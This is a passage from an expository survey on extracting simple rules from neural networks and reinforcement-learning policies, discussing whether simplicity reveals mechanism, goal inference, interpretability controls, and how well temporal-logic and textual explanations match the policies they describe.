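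The step from the function to the mechanism has no such support. For example, three of the twelve settings that compute "always 0" share the shortest rule, "never", but produce that output in different ways. The first has both weights at 0 and a bias of −1.5, so it ignores the signals. The second has both weights at −1 and a bias of −0.5, so each signal pushes the total further down. The third has weights of 1 and 0 and a bias of −1.5, so x pushes the total up but never far enough to change the output. If the bias is raised by 1, the first setting still always outputs 0, but the third computes "x".

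In this example, the constants are common because many different settings of the weights compute them, so observing a constant reveals little about which setting produced it. "x and y" is rare, and anyone who observes it can work out the weights exactly. A bias towards simple functions therefore makes it easier to guess which function a network computes, but harder to infer the mechanism. The count of settings exaggerates this problem in larger networks, where many settings differ only trivially, for example in the order of the hidden units. But it gives no reason to expect the weights to follow the steps of the shortest formula.

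Computer science has long distinguished a function from the procedures that compute it. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, also distinguishes an algorithm from the programs that implement it, using two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor as an example. One version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and the other divides the larger by the smaller and keeps the remainder. For 48 and 18, the first performs five subtractions and the second performs three divisions, with remainders 12, 6 and 0. Both return 6.

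Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, because repeated subtraction is one way to get a remainder. The reverse is false, because a program could find the remainder by long division. The remainder version is shorter because it leaves one step unspecified, and an extracted rule can be short for the same reason.

### Shortest in which language?

The parity of ten bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. In a language with "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two parts is true, the rule for parity is a chain of ten literals (a literal is a signal or its negation):

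x1 xor x2 xor … xor x10.

The truth-table algorithm from the previous section lacks this connective. It writes rules in disjunctive normal form, as "and" clauses joined by "or". Every clause of a parity rule must then include all ten bits, because a clause that left one out would be true of two states that differ only in that bit and so have opposite parities. Each clause therefore covers one state. Half of the 1,024 states have odd parity, so the shortest rule has 512 clauses of ten literals, or 5,120 literals in total.

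A language with exclusive or makes some rules shorter and others longer. One such language joins "and" clauses by exclusive or and has no "not", so "x or y" becomes "x xor y xor (x and y)". The rule "at least one of the ten bits is 1" takes ten literals in disjunctive normal form, but here it needs 1,023 clauses, one for every non-empty selection of bits. Those clauses contain 5,120 literals, as many as parity needs in disjunctive normal form. Whether parity is 512 times longer or 512 times shorter than "at least one" therefore depends on which of the two languages the analyst uses.

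A network can also compute parity without using either language's steps. One such network has ten hidden units. The first outputs 1 if at least one bit is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds the outputs of the odd-numbered units and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. With three bits on, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 0. The ten-literal chain agrees with this network on every input, but the network works by counting, and none of its units computes the exclusive or of any two bits.

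A theorem does limit how much the choice of language can matter. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x in a programming language L, written K_L(x), is the length of the shortest program in L that outputs x. For any two general-purpose languages L and M, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_L(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ c.

By the invariance theorem, the lengths of an object's shortest programs in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant c, which doesn't depend on the object. A program written in one language can be run in the other by putting a translator in front of it, so c is the length of the longer of the two translators. For very large objects, this constant hardly matters.

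The constant c, the length of the translator between two languages, matters a great deal for short rules. The theorem guarantees that the languages rank two rules in the same order only if the rules' lengths differ by more than 2c. If c is 1,000 bits, the lengths must differ by more than 2,000 bits, and most readable rules are shorter than that. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that c can be arbitrarily large, and that somebody could design a language in which a favourite explanation has the one-character program "0". Researchers would like to exclude such languages as unreasonable, but how to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

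Even this weak guarantee does not apply to rule extraction. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so tools search restricted languages of formulas, which the theorem does not cover. For parity, no constant limits the gap between the lengths of the two rules. For n bits, they have n and n × 2^(n−1) literals, so with twenty bits the lengths are 20 and 10,485,760.

### Goals and their opposites

People often explain an agent's behaviour by saying what it wants and treating its actions as more or less competent attempts to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann studied whether an observer can find a person's goals by looking for the simplest such explanation of the person's behaviour.

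A reward function R represents what the person wants by assigning a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each state. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and irrationality. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. The observer already knows π completely, so observing more behaviour cannot help.

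One example is a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house that only one hand can beat. Bob has been betting as though he holds that hand. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and has judged from the cards that Bob is probably bluffing. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants him to enjoy a big win, and has judged from his manner that he has the winning hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

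Three other pairs are compatible with any policy at all:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and follows a routine |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for the others | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for the others | She dislikes every action she takes and always picks the worst |

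These pairs are degenerate because either the planner or the reward function is just the policy in another form. They are also among the shortest compatible pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this by starting from the shortest compatible pair. One brief instruction applies its planner to its reward function, which produces π, and a few more turn π into any of the pairs in the table. If these instructions take c bits in total, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair. The constant c is small in any language that expresses such simple operations briefly.

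A second construction reverses the goal. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then (−p, −R) yields the same policy as (p, R), and the two pairs differ in length by at most c, so simplicity does not distinguish Alice's real goal from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, and argue informally, that any sensible pair, meaning one that fits human judgements about who wants what, is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. A sensible pair has to specify the size of each bias, such as how much an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for a bottle of wine, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate. It must also settle questions about rationality on which cultures, individuals and even the same person at different times disagree. And despite a very long search, nobody has found a simple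 procedure that derives people's goals from their behaviour.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not solve the observer's problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that add a program's running time to its length, and sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs remain near the minimum. Limiting only the reward function's complexity fails because a reward of 0 everywhere is as simple as possible, and limiting only the planner's complexity fails because the planner that takes the highest immediate reward is very simple. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs in the table, but a combination that uses one degenerate pair in half of the states and another in the rest can still meet the requirement.

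The error could be harmful in a machine that tries to help. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues on agents that do not know which reward function is correct. Whatever such an agent does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best achievable outcome by at least half the greatest possible shortfall.

If the theorem's construction discredits Occam's razor for goals, it seems to discredit it for physics too, where simplicity has served well. The history of the universe also splits in many ways into laws and a starting state. In one degenerate split, a "law" prints the whole history whatever the starting state. But the shortest description of the history may already consist of the true laws and the true starting state. The degenerate split is then a few bits longer, because it is built from the true one. The same could hold for a person whose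 behaviour really did come from a compact planner and a compact reward function.

This reply is effective against the conjecture because it shows that the true pair need not be much longer than its degenerate rivals. It is less effective against the proven part, because the pair with the opposite goal is still about as short as the true one, and a pair that is a few bits shorter in one language may not be shorter in another.

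Another reply is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote two short programs for Alice. The first estimates Bob's chances from the cards and calls if Alice will probably win. The second estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if she will probably lose. Anyone who reads the code can tell which Alice wants the money. This works only if variables with names like "probability of winning" represent what their names suggest, and the states of a brain or a neural network are not labelled. On the AI Alignment Forum, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of a human brain would help, and guessed that it would not without a function that turns the model into beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong left his answer for a later post.

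People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about goals and rationality that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. An analyst who reports that a driving policy "wants" to avoid collisions also relies on such assumptions, even if she has a perfect rule for its actions.

### When two explanations tie for smallest

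In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found places in the brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly argues that a method for explaining neural networks cannot be trusted on its own if it still returns an explanation when the network contains no relevant mechanism.

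One of its experiments used BERT, a network trained on text. On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, a simple classifier using BERT's activations distinguished praise from criticism much better than chance. The same classifier also did well on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The trained network's advantage over the copies was not statistically significant at any layer, although it tended to grow in the later layers.

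Rule extraction needs the same control. In the small unit described above, 24 of the 36 settings yield the rule "always" or "never" with perfect fidelity, although none was trained. An analyst can extract rules from B random networks in the same way as from the trained one, count the number k whose rules fit at least as well as the trained network's, and compute (k + 1)/(B + 1). This p-value limits the risk of mistaking the product of random weights for a discovery. With 20 random networks, its lowest possible value is 0.048.

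A harder problem arises when several explanations are all genuinely good. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states it through three choices that every interpretability method makes, openly or not. The first is a set of queries about the network, with a weight for each, such as "what does it output on this input?" or "what would it output if this unit were zero?". Then comes the set of admissible explanations, such as all rules in some language or all circuits (a circuit is a subset of the network's components). Last is a discrepancy, a measure of how far the explanation's answer to a query is from the network's. The risk of an explanation e is its average discrepancy:

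L(e) = average over queries q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

The best explanation is the one with the lowest risk. It is identifiable if any other admissible explanation with equally low risk differs from it only in ways the analyst decided in advance to ignore. Fidelity is the special case in which every query is about the output on an ordinary input. Adding queries about interchange interventions makes the same formula a test of the internal steps.

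An appendix to the paper works through a very small case. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, "left" and "right", each copy X, and the output is the logical OR of the two. The output always equals X, and either node alone is enough to produce it. The admissible explanations are the four possible circuits: neither node, left only, right only, or both. Each circuit's prediction is the output the network would give if the nodes outside that circuit were fixed at 0.

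| | Output with no intervention | Output with left forced to 1 | Output with right forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | X | 1 | 1 |
| Both nodes | X | 1 | 1 |
| Left only | X | 1 | X |
| Right only | X | X | 1 |
| Neither node | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the only query is the ordinary output, the circuits "left only", "right only" and "both" all have zero risk. A preference for small circuits eliminates "both". Swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged but turns "left only" into "right only", so any measure of simplicity that treats the nodes alike must give these two circuits the same score. A language with a shorter name for "left" would break the tie, but the choice would then depend on the naming.

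Interventions show that neither one-node circuit matches the network. Forcing the left node to 1 makes the network output 1 whatever the input, but "right only" predicts X, which is wrong when X is 0. "Left only" fails in the same way when the right node is forced to 1. Suppose the two inputs are equally common and five queries have equal weight: the ordinary output, and the output with each node forced to 0 and to 1. The risk is 0.2 for each one-node circuit, 0.7 for the empty circuit and 0 for the circuit with both nodes.

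So the correct explanation is the largest of the four. Preferring small circuits had already ruled it out, and still left two candidates to choose between. Judged by outputs alone, a redundant pathway looks like needless complexity, so any preference for short explanations will remove it.

Simplicity still has a use in this framework. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two sources of ambiguity. The first is underspecification, where many models fit the observations and it is unclear which will hold beyond them. The main remedy is to restrict the admissible explanations, for instance to short ones. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several pathways that are each sufficient, and the remedy is to ask more queries. If at least one explanation answers every query correctly, adding queries can reduce the number of such explanations but never increase it.

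The example is favourable in one respect, because the interventions that would separate the pathways were known in advance. Two pathways in a large network may be redundant in some contexts but not others, and finding interventions that separate them is an open problem. In small trained networks, many incompatible circuits can also remain after researchers select for both fit and small size.

### Simplicity as evidence and as assumption

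Despite these results, some researchers still treat simplicity as a sign of truth. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) list explanatory virtues for research on the mechanisms of neural networks, drawn from four traditions in the philosophy of science. By a virtue they mean a property that reliably indicates truth, other things being equal. They count simplicity among the three most important, along with fruitfulness, which is success in predicting new data, and being hard to vary, which means that no small edit to the explanation improves its balance of accuracy against complexity.

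They argue, in part, that accuracy is not enough. A record of every multiplication a network performs on an input is a perfectly accurate, causal account of the output, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. Conspiracy theories are another warning, since they often account for odd facts and connect many events, but only by being very complex.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three meanings of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation. Conciseness is its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down given what the reader already knows. Complexity, in their usage, is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation.

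Parsimony, written length, and the length of the shortest program that generates a rule can rank rules differently. A rule with the single threshold 0.7318264 is more parsimonious than one with the two thresholds 0.5 and 0.25, but it takes more digits to write. A rule that contains the first thousand digits of pi is long when written out, but a short program can generate those digits.

The choice of simplicity measure has practical effects. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, and their designers usually measure parsimony by counting the active features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that replacing this count with description length solved three problems, including unwanted splitting of features and the lack of a unique answer. They still consider it an open question which measure of simplicity is right for interpretability,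 so it is hard to treat "the simplest explanation" as a definite object.

They also use simplicity to choose only between valid explanations. To be valid, an explanation must, among other things, refer to real entities within the network and trace a step-by-step causal chain. They criticise explanations that only sort inputs into groups because these lack such a chain. By that standard, a formula fitted to a policy's outputs does not yet qualify. The virtues could favour one account of the network's parts over another, but they do not turn a summary of behaviour into such an account.

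Ayonrinde and Jaburi's most promising example is the method of compact proofs. An analyst starts from a network's weights and uses an explanation of the network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. The explanation is good if the bound is tight and the proof takes little computation. They report that Gross and colleagues got tighter bounds and shorter proofs from more faithful explanations. The method measures the simplicity of an argument about the weights, so this simplicity has some connection with the mechanism. The method has not yet produced informative bounds for much larger networks.

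McCormick (2026), in *Position*, is more guarded. He accepts that a preference for simplicity often works and has guided scientific progress, but he calls it an identifying assumption, meaning a premise used to choose among mechanisms that fit the data equally well. He illustrates the danger of relying on it with Mendel's peas. When Mendel crossed hybrid plants with each other, the offspring showed four combinations of shape and colour in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel proposed that each plant inherits two factors for each trait, one from each parent, and that one version of each factor dominates. McCormick constructs a deliberately simple rival, in which shape and colour are two weighted coin flips that each give the dominant form with probability 3/4. The four combinations then have probabilities 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16, which match Mendel's ratio.

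On those counts alone, Occam's razor would favour the coin model, which doesn't involve parents. Crossing a hybrid with a plant that shows both recessive traits distinguishes the two accounts, because Mendel's rule predicts equal numbers of all four kinds while the coin model still predicts 9:3:3:1.

McCormick also trained sixty small networks, from different random starts, to predict offspring from the parents' appearance. When trained only on hybrid crosses, networks that predicted almost equally well still disagreed about the new cross, with a total difference in probabilities of 0.095. When he added other crosses and labelled each one, the disagreement fell to 0.029.

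He supports the general point with a short proof. Suppose two mechanisms produce exactly the same distribution of data, but the correct answer to some question differs between them. Any procedure that uses only the data behaves identically in both cases, so its chances of being right in the two cases add up to at most 1. It is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one case. More data of the same kind does not change this. Choosing the shortest answer is one such procedure, and it does well only if the true mechanism tends to be the one that is short in the analyst's language.

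The disagreement with Ayonrinde and Jaburi is about whether simplicity is itself evidence. The Occam bound shows that it can be, for claims about outputs on the distribution the samples came from. No comparable theorem connects the shortest formula with the steps inside a network. Without one, McCormick's position is the safer of the two, because it takes an analyst little effort and shows readers where the conclusion came from. He asks anyone who selects a mechanism for its simplicity to state the criterion of simplicity, the alternatives that remain without it, and the observations that would distinguish those alternatives.

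Such a declaration is easy to write for the parity rule. The criterion is the number of literals in a language that includes exclusive or. One alternative is a network that counts the 1s. The analyst can distinguish it from a network that works along the chain from left to right by comparing the hidden values on 1100000000 and 0000000011, which each have two 1s, but in different places. In the counting network, each of the ten hidden values is the same on both inputs. In the chain network, the running parity after the first bit is 1 on the first input and 0 on the second.

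## How closely extracted rules match what networks do

Fidelity is fairly easy to measure for a classifier, because it can be tested on any representative set of inputs. For a policy, the result depends on whether the test states come from the network's runs or the rule's, because when the rule chooses the actions, it soon reaches states that the network's runs don't include.

### Whose states to test on

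Suppose a decision tree copies a driving network and chooses a different action in 1% of the states that the network visits. Over 200 steps, the chance that the tree matches the network at every step is 0.99^200, or about 13%. After the first mismatch, the car may be in a state unlike those used to fit the tree, where the error rate can be far above 1%. Researchers call this compounding error because each mistake makes the next one more likely.

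VIPER (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) was an early response to this problem for decision trees. According to *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025), VIPER lets the tree choose the actions and records what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches. This reduces compounding error but requires access to the network throughout. Dispoto and colleagues' own method works from a fixed set of recorded runs.

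Rules that give the same actions in ordinary traffic start to give different ones in states just off the usual path, so a test that leaves those states out is a weak test of an explanation, as well as of how the tree would drive.

### Training a network for each formula

A temporal formula describes whole runs, so it can't be compared with a network action by action. The simplest test is to count how many of the network's recorded runs satisfy the formula, but uninformative formulas also score well on this test. For example, "Eventually the car reaches its space or hits a wall or hits another car" is true of almost any run of any parking policy.

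Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023), in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call these "catch-all" explanations. To avoid such explanations, they train a new network to satisfy each candidate formula and compare its action probabilities with those of the target network at sampled states. A catch-all formula gives the new network little guidance, so its actions should differ from those of a target network that heads for the parking space.

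The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. For a candidate formula φ and a state s, it is

D(s) = sum over actions a of π_φ(a|s) × ln[π_φ(a|s) / π(a|s)],

where π is the target and π_φ is the network trained on φ. Suppose the target brakes with probability 0.9 in some state. If π_φ also brakes with probability 0.9, the divergence is 0. If π_φ comes from a catch-all formula and brakes with probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. The final score averages D over the sampled states. States where the target strongly prefers one action get more weight, and states where all its actions are equally likely get none.

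Every candidate has the form "eventually F, and always G" and uses each available fact exactly once. The candidates are therefore about equally long, and the method selects by closeness of behaviour rather than by length, as other methods do. The search starts from a random formula, tests the formulas that differ from it in one choice, and moves to the best of them. This takes a lot of computation. In a simulated game of capture the flag, the first search tested 52 of the 640 possible formulas and trained three networks for each.

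In three tasks, Yuasa and colleagues trained the target on a known formula and checked whether the search would find it.

| Task | Possible formulas | Searches that found the right formula | Divergence of the right formula | Divergence of the closest rival that a search returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | 640 | 2 of 10 | 0.00000008 | 0.00000015 |
| Parking | 96 | 3 of 8 | 0.00 | 0.00046 |
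| Robot navigation | 96 | 6 of 8 | 0.00 | 0.00026 |

Most searches in the first two tasks got stuck at a wrong formula, but the right one had the lowest divergence each time, so keeping the best result from several searches was enough to find it. A divergence of 0.00 is surprisingly low for two networks trained from different random starts. Training on the same formula with the same settings may have reproduced the target, which would make the test easier than working out the purpose of an unfamiliar network.

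The divergence score is also hard to interpret on its own. In the parking task, two searches ended at a formula under which the car must eventually be near a wall and must never reach its parking space. That formula's divergence was 0.00074, which would look like excellent agreement to a reader who didn't know that the winning formula scored 0.00.

Yuasa and colleagues also looked for a formula to fit a navigation network that they had not trained on any formula. The network's reward depended on its distance to the goal and on reaching the goal or a hazard, and it reached the goal about 60% of the time. The best formula was "eventually the robot is at the goal or away from the vase, and it always avoids hazards", with a divergence of 3.0501 × 10^−4. They consider this reasonable because the network sometimes missed the goal and had no penalty for hitting the vase. But the first half of the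 formula becomes true as soon as the robot is away from the vase, so only the part about hazards is informative.

Five of the eight searches ended at a different formula, which requires that the robot is eventually not at the goal and is never in a hazard while touching a vase. A robot that starts away from the goal meets the first condition immediately, and the second excludes very little. Almost any behavior therefore satisfies the formula, yet its divergence was 3.0504 × 10^−4. The other two searches returned a formula that lets the robot enter hazards, with a divergence of 3.0508 × 10^−4. The three scores are within 0.03% of each other, although the formulas differ on whether the robot must avoid hazards. The researchers trained only one network per formula in this task, so chance variation in training could easily account for the order.

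The method also assumes that the target is close to optimal for some formula. This avoids the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, that many combinations of goal and competence can explain the same behaviour. If the target performs poorly, the formula that best imitates it may describe its failures. Yuasa and colleagues interpreted one of the losing parking formulas as a description of occasional collisions.

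### Telling a policy from a random walk

Weighted signal temporal logic attaches a number to each condition in a temporal formula to show how much the condition matters. In *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2026) present TLNet, a network whose weights are the weights of such a formula. They collect 500 runs from a policy and 500 from an agent that moves at random, and train TLNet to tell them apart. Before training, they remove conditions that look alike in both groups. During training, they penalise repetition and delete the smallest weights round by round.

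Accuracy in this work is the share of withheld runs that the formula assigns to the right group. It does not measure agreement on actions, and many formulas can score well. The table shows the formula that each of four methods returned most often in one version of capture the flag, where the policy controls the blue agent. The accuracies are averages over ten training runs.

| Method | Most frequent formula | Accuracy |
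|---|---|---|
| TLNet | Eventually blue is at the red flag, and always blue is at the red flag or red is away from the blue flag | 0.95 |
| NN-TLI, which deletes weights that don't affect accuracy | A formula with seven conditions | 0.95 |
| STONE, which keeps the three largest weights | Eventually both agents are outside blue territory | 0.95 |
| Decision tree | Eventually blue is at the red flag, or red is at the blue flag, or blue is outside its own territory | 0.95 |

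An agent that moves at random seldom gets far, so almost any sign of purposeful movement will separate its runs from the target policy's. Yuasa and colleagues also used a comparison group in which the agent always took the policy's least likely action, and the results hardly changed, but those runs are also easy to tell apart from the target's. A competent policy with a different goal would be a harder comparison, and it would show whether the formula captures what is particular to the target.

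In another task, a robot arm had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle. TLNet and the decision tree both reached an accuracy of 0.99, but their formulas had no condition in common. TLNet's formula required that the block eventually reach the target and that, at all times, either the gripper be at the block or the block be at the target. The tree's formula required that the gripper never touch the obstacle. Avoiding the obstacle was part of the task, but TLNet's formula omitted it, probably because the sampled runs contained too few contacts.

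STONE's formula for the pushing task was "the block is always at the target". It had an accuracy of 0.97 even though, as Yuasa and colleagues point out, no run can satisfy it. The formula probably scored well because "always" is less strict in these networks. At each moment, the condition has a value r between −1 and 1, which is negative when the condition fails. The network averages these values, weighting each by e^(−r/0.5) so that lower values count for more. If a condition narrowly fails (r = −0.2) for the first tenth of a run and clearly holds (r = 0.9) for the rest, the weighted average is 0.35. This is positive, so "always" counts as true. Someone who takes "always" literally will think the formula claims more than the experiment tested.

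TLNet's formulas reflect an agent's behaviour more than its stated reward. The researchers rewarded the blue agent for eliminating the red one in one scenario but not in another. The blue agent had good reason to eliminate its opponent in both, since that protected its flag. TLNet returned the same formula each time, with weights of 0.30 and 0.70 on its last two conditions in the first scenario and 0.31 and 0.69 in the second.

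### Does a shorter rule match less well?

TLNet's shorter formulas were no less accurate than its longer ones. With pruning switched off, accuracy in capture the flag fell from 0.95 to 0.78. However, each round of pruning came with another round of training, so the pruned formulas also had the advantage of more training. The published conciseness scores are also hard to use. TLNet's pushing formula has one condition in its first half and two in its second, so it should score 0.75 by the stated definition, but the reported score is 0.42.

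Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, provide a more direct test, because their rules choose actions. They run a trained network for 10,000 steps and sort each measurement into levels such as "low" and "high". For each action, they group similar states, drop the rare ones, and list the facts that all the remaining states in a group share. Each list is a condition, which they turn into text such as "I do this when speed is low and tilt is high". To turn the text back into rules, they choose the action that the network takes most often under the matching condition, or under the nearest condition if none matches.

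The baseline is the system by Hayes and Shah, which shortens a truth table with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm. It returned no explanation in two of the four tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a weak car out of a valley. Because only "high" and "low" were available, every combination of facts occurred in the record for an action, and the shortest formula that covers every combination is "always", which contains no conditions. In a spacecraft landing task, the baseline needed 56.9 conditions on average and matched 42.8% of the network's actions. The newer method matched 41.4% with 24.4 conditions, less than half as many.

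Terra and colleagues measured these matches on the same 10,000 steps they used to build the rules. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the rules match the network in new states. They can also favor longer rule sets, which can fit peculiarities of the log.

The table shows how results on the valley task change as the vocabulary grows. Recall is the match rate averaged over the three actions, so a rare action counts as much as a common one. The last column gives the time taken when the rules controlled the car instead of the network, as a percentage of the time limit, so lower is better.

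| Levels per measurement | Conditions | Same action as the network | Recall | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9 | 87.9% | 62.7% | 69.7% |
| 3 | 12.0 | 90.0% | 73.7% | 69.9% |
| 4 | 13.9 | 88.2% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
| 5 | 15.7 | 91.6% | 91.6% | 68.8% |
| 6 | 21.1 | 90.5% | 91.1% | 81.7% |
| 7 | 19.0 | 89.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% |

Going from two levels to five doubles the length of the rule set and raises the match rate by less than four points, but raises recall by 29 points. A rule set that never predicts one of three actions correctly can have a recall of at most 66.7%, so the two-level rules may have missed one action almost completely, which would not be visible in their match rate of 87.9%. Beyond five levels, the rules get longer without matching better. Finer levels leave fewer examples of each combination, and at seven levels, 9% of the states in the record matched no condition.

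Where the levels begin and end can matter more than how many there are. Terra and colleagues compared splitting a measurement at its median with splitting it at boundaries chosen by a small decision tree to best separate the network's actions. In the landing task, the two rule sets had almost the same length (24.5 and 24.4 conditions), but the median rules matched 33.8% of the network's actions and the tree-based rules matched 49.0%. In a fourth task, tilting the antennas of a mobile phone network, the tree-based rules were shorter (16.0 conditions against 19.7) and matched more actions (78.2% against 67.1%).

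A small calculation shows why the vocabulary has this much influence. Suppose a network receives two signals, x and y, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and brakes when x + y is greater than 1. If the rules can use sums, one condition describes the network exactly. If they can only take forms like "x is above 0.2 and y is above 0.7", they have to approximate a diagonal line with a staircase. A staircase of k equal steps disagrees with the network on a fraction 1/(4k) of the square, so five rules are wrong 5% of the time and 25 rules are wrong 1% of the time. With a third signal, the boundary becomes a sloping plane, and steps of the same width take up to 25 × 25 = 625 rules. Someone who saw only those rules would think the network was complicated.

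In classifiers, too, a shorter set of rules can be more faithful to the network. A 2026 study of graph classifiers, networks that sort items using the links between them, compared two extraction methods on Cora, a collection of scientific papers linked by citations. One method reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, while the other reached 78.6% with 318. Both used trees of the same depth, so the difference may come from the conditions available to each tree.

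Among rules written in the same language, there is a trade-off between brevity and fit, because the best rule of at most 20 conditions always fits the data at least as well as the best rule of at most 10. This isn't guaranteed for rules in different languages, and the parity rule is a counterexample.

### Matching outputs and doing the task

A surrogate can match a network's outputs closely and still be worse than the network at its task. Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to the outputs of a network that predicts a number, and measured agreement by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. The surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the correct answers, compared with 0.87 for the network. A linear model fitted directly to the correct answers scored 0.78.

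These numbers are compatible, because a fidelity of 0.92 puts only loose limits on the surrogate's performance. Suppose the correct answers and the network's outputs both have a variance of 1. The network's typical error is then √0.13, or 0.36, and the surrogate typically differs from the network by √0.08, or 0.28. If these differences add to the network's errors, the surrogate's error can reach 0.64, which gives an R² of 0.59. If they offset the errors, R² can be as high as 0.99.

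Eshbaugh's comparison measures fit to the task. It does not show whether the network internally computes anything like a weighted sum, and a surrogate that scored 0.87 on the task would not show that either.

In the antenna task, the rules that matched the network least did the task best. Terra and colleagues let four rule sets control the antennas and compared their total reward with the network's.

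| Controller | Conditions | Same action as the network | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Shah's system, two levels | 17.0 | 72.0% | 10.54 |
| New method, two levels, adjusted to avoid conflicting conditions | 16.8 | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| New method, six levels, adjusted for fidelity | 20.0 | 80.2% | 10.10 |
| New method, six levels, no adjustment | 21.4 | 78.9% | 9.94 |
| Network | – | – | 11.08 |

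The second rule set disagrees with the network on almost 30% of recorded decisions but still earns 98% of the network's reward. The differences between the rule sets are small, and the simulation took a lot of computation, so their exact order may not be reliable. Terra and colleagues sensibly conclude that an operator should use six levels to explain the network and two to replace it.

A surrogate can have high fidelity and low reward, or the reverse, because fidelity counts every decision equally. Dispoto and colleagues give the example of financial trading, where the price hardly moves most of the time, so whether an agent buys makes little difference. Suppose 99 of 100 decisions are like this and the last one determines the whole profit. A surrogate that gets every decision right except the last has 99% fidelity and earns nothing, although getting only the last one right would earn the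 whole profit with 1% fidelity.

Their method therefore uses the advantage of an action, which is the agent's expected return after taking that action minus its average expected return in that state. They train a linear surrogate both to reproduce the expert's action probabilities and to favour actions with a high advantage. In one experiment, the expert balanced a pole by choosing among 100 actions. The researchers passed each action through a sine curve that covers two full cycles, so about four different actions produced nearly the same force. A fidelity score would count a swap between two of those actions as an error, even though the cart would move in almost the same way. A linear policy trained only to imitate the expert performed close to it, and adding the advantage made the return higher and steadier. In a version of the valley task with 50 actions, imitation alone was enough.

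The method comes with a theoretical guarantee. For rewards between 0 and 1, it has the form

J_I − J_E ≥ A − [γ / (2(1 − γ)³)] × d².

Here J_I and J_E are the expected returns of the surrogate and the expert, and A is the average advantage of the surrogate's choices, calculated from the expert's values. The factor γ sets how much future rewards count, and d is the total difference in action probabilities in the state where the two policies differ most. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the highest possible return is 100 and the factor in front of d² is 495,000. To keep the last term below 1, the two policies must differ by less than about 0.0014 in every state. If both policies are deterministic and choose different actions in even one state, d is 2 and the bound is useless. The inequality can therefore guide what the surrogate should learn, but it cannot guarantee the performance of a readable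 rule that is only mostly right.

The trading experiment shows how easily a surrogate's good performance can lead to claims about the expert. The expert was a set of decision trees, not a neural network, and used many measurements of prices and orders. The surrogate relied almost entirely on two of them and amounted to a simple rule: buy if the best current offer to buy is for more units than the best current offer to sell, and sell if it is for fewer. Its profits were satisfactory compared with the expert's, and Dispoto and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned this rule. But their own analysis found that most of the measurements were important to the expert, which is evidence against this conclusion. Linear models are also limited in what they can express, so a surrogate may rely on two measurements because it cannot use the others.

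One could test this claim without looking inside the expert by holding the sizes of the two offers fixed, varying everything else, and checking whether the expert's action changes. If it does, the expert does not follow the rule, regardless of the profits. Dispoto and colleagues compare returns but do not report how often the two policies choose the same action.

### When the inputs change

Varying the inputs in this way is a small, deliberate distribution shift. In 2023, Friedman and colleagues showed why such tests are necessary. They compared trained networks with simplified versions and found that the two agreed closely on data like the training data but disagreed on data that differed systematically from it. Simplifying a network can remove the part that handles unfamiliar inputs while having little effect on familiar ones.

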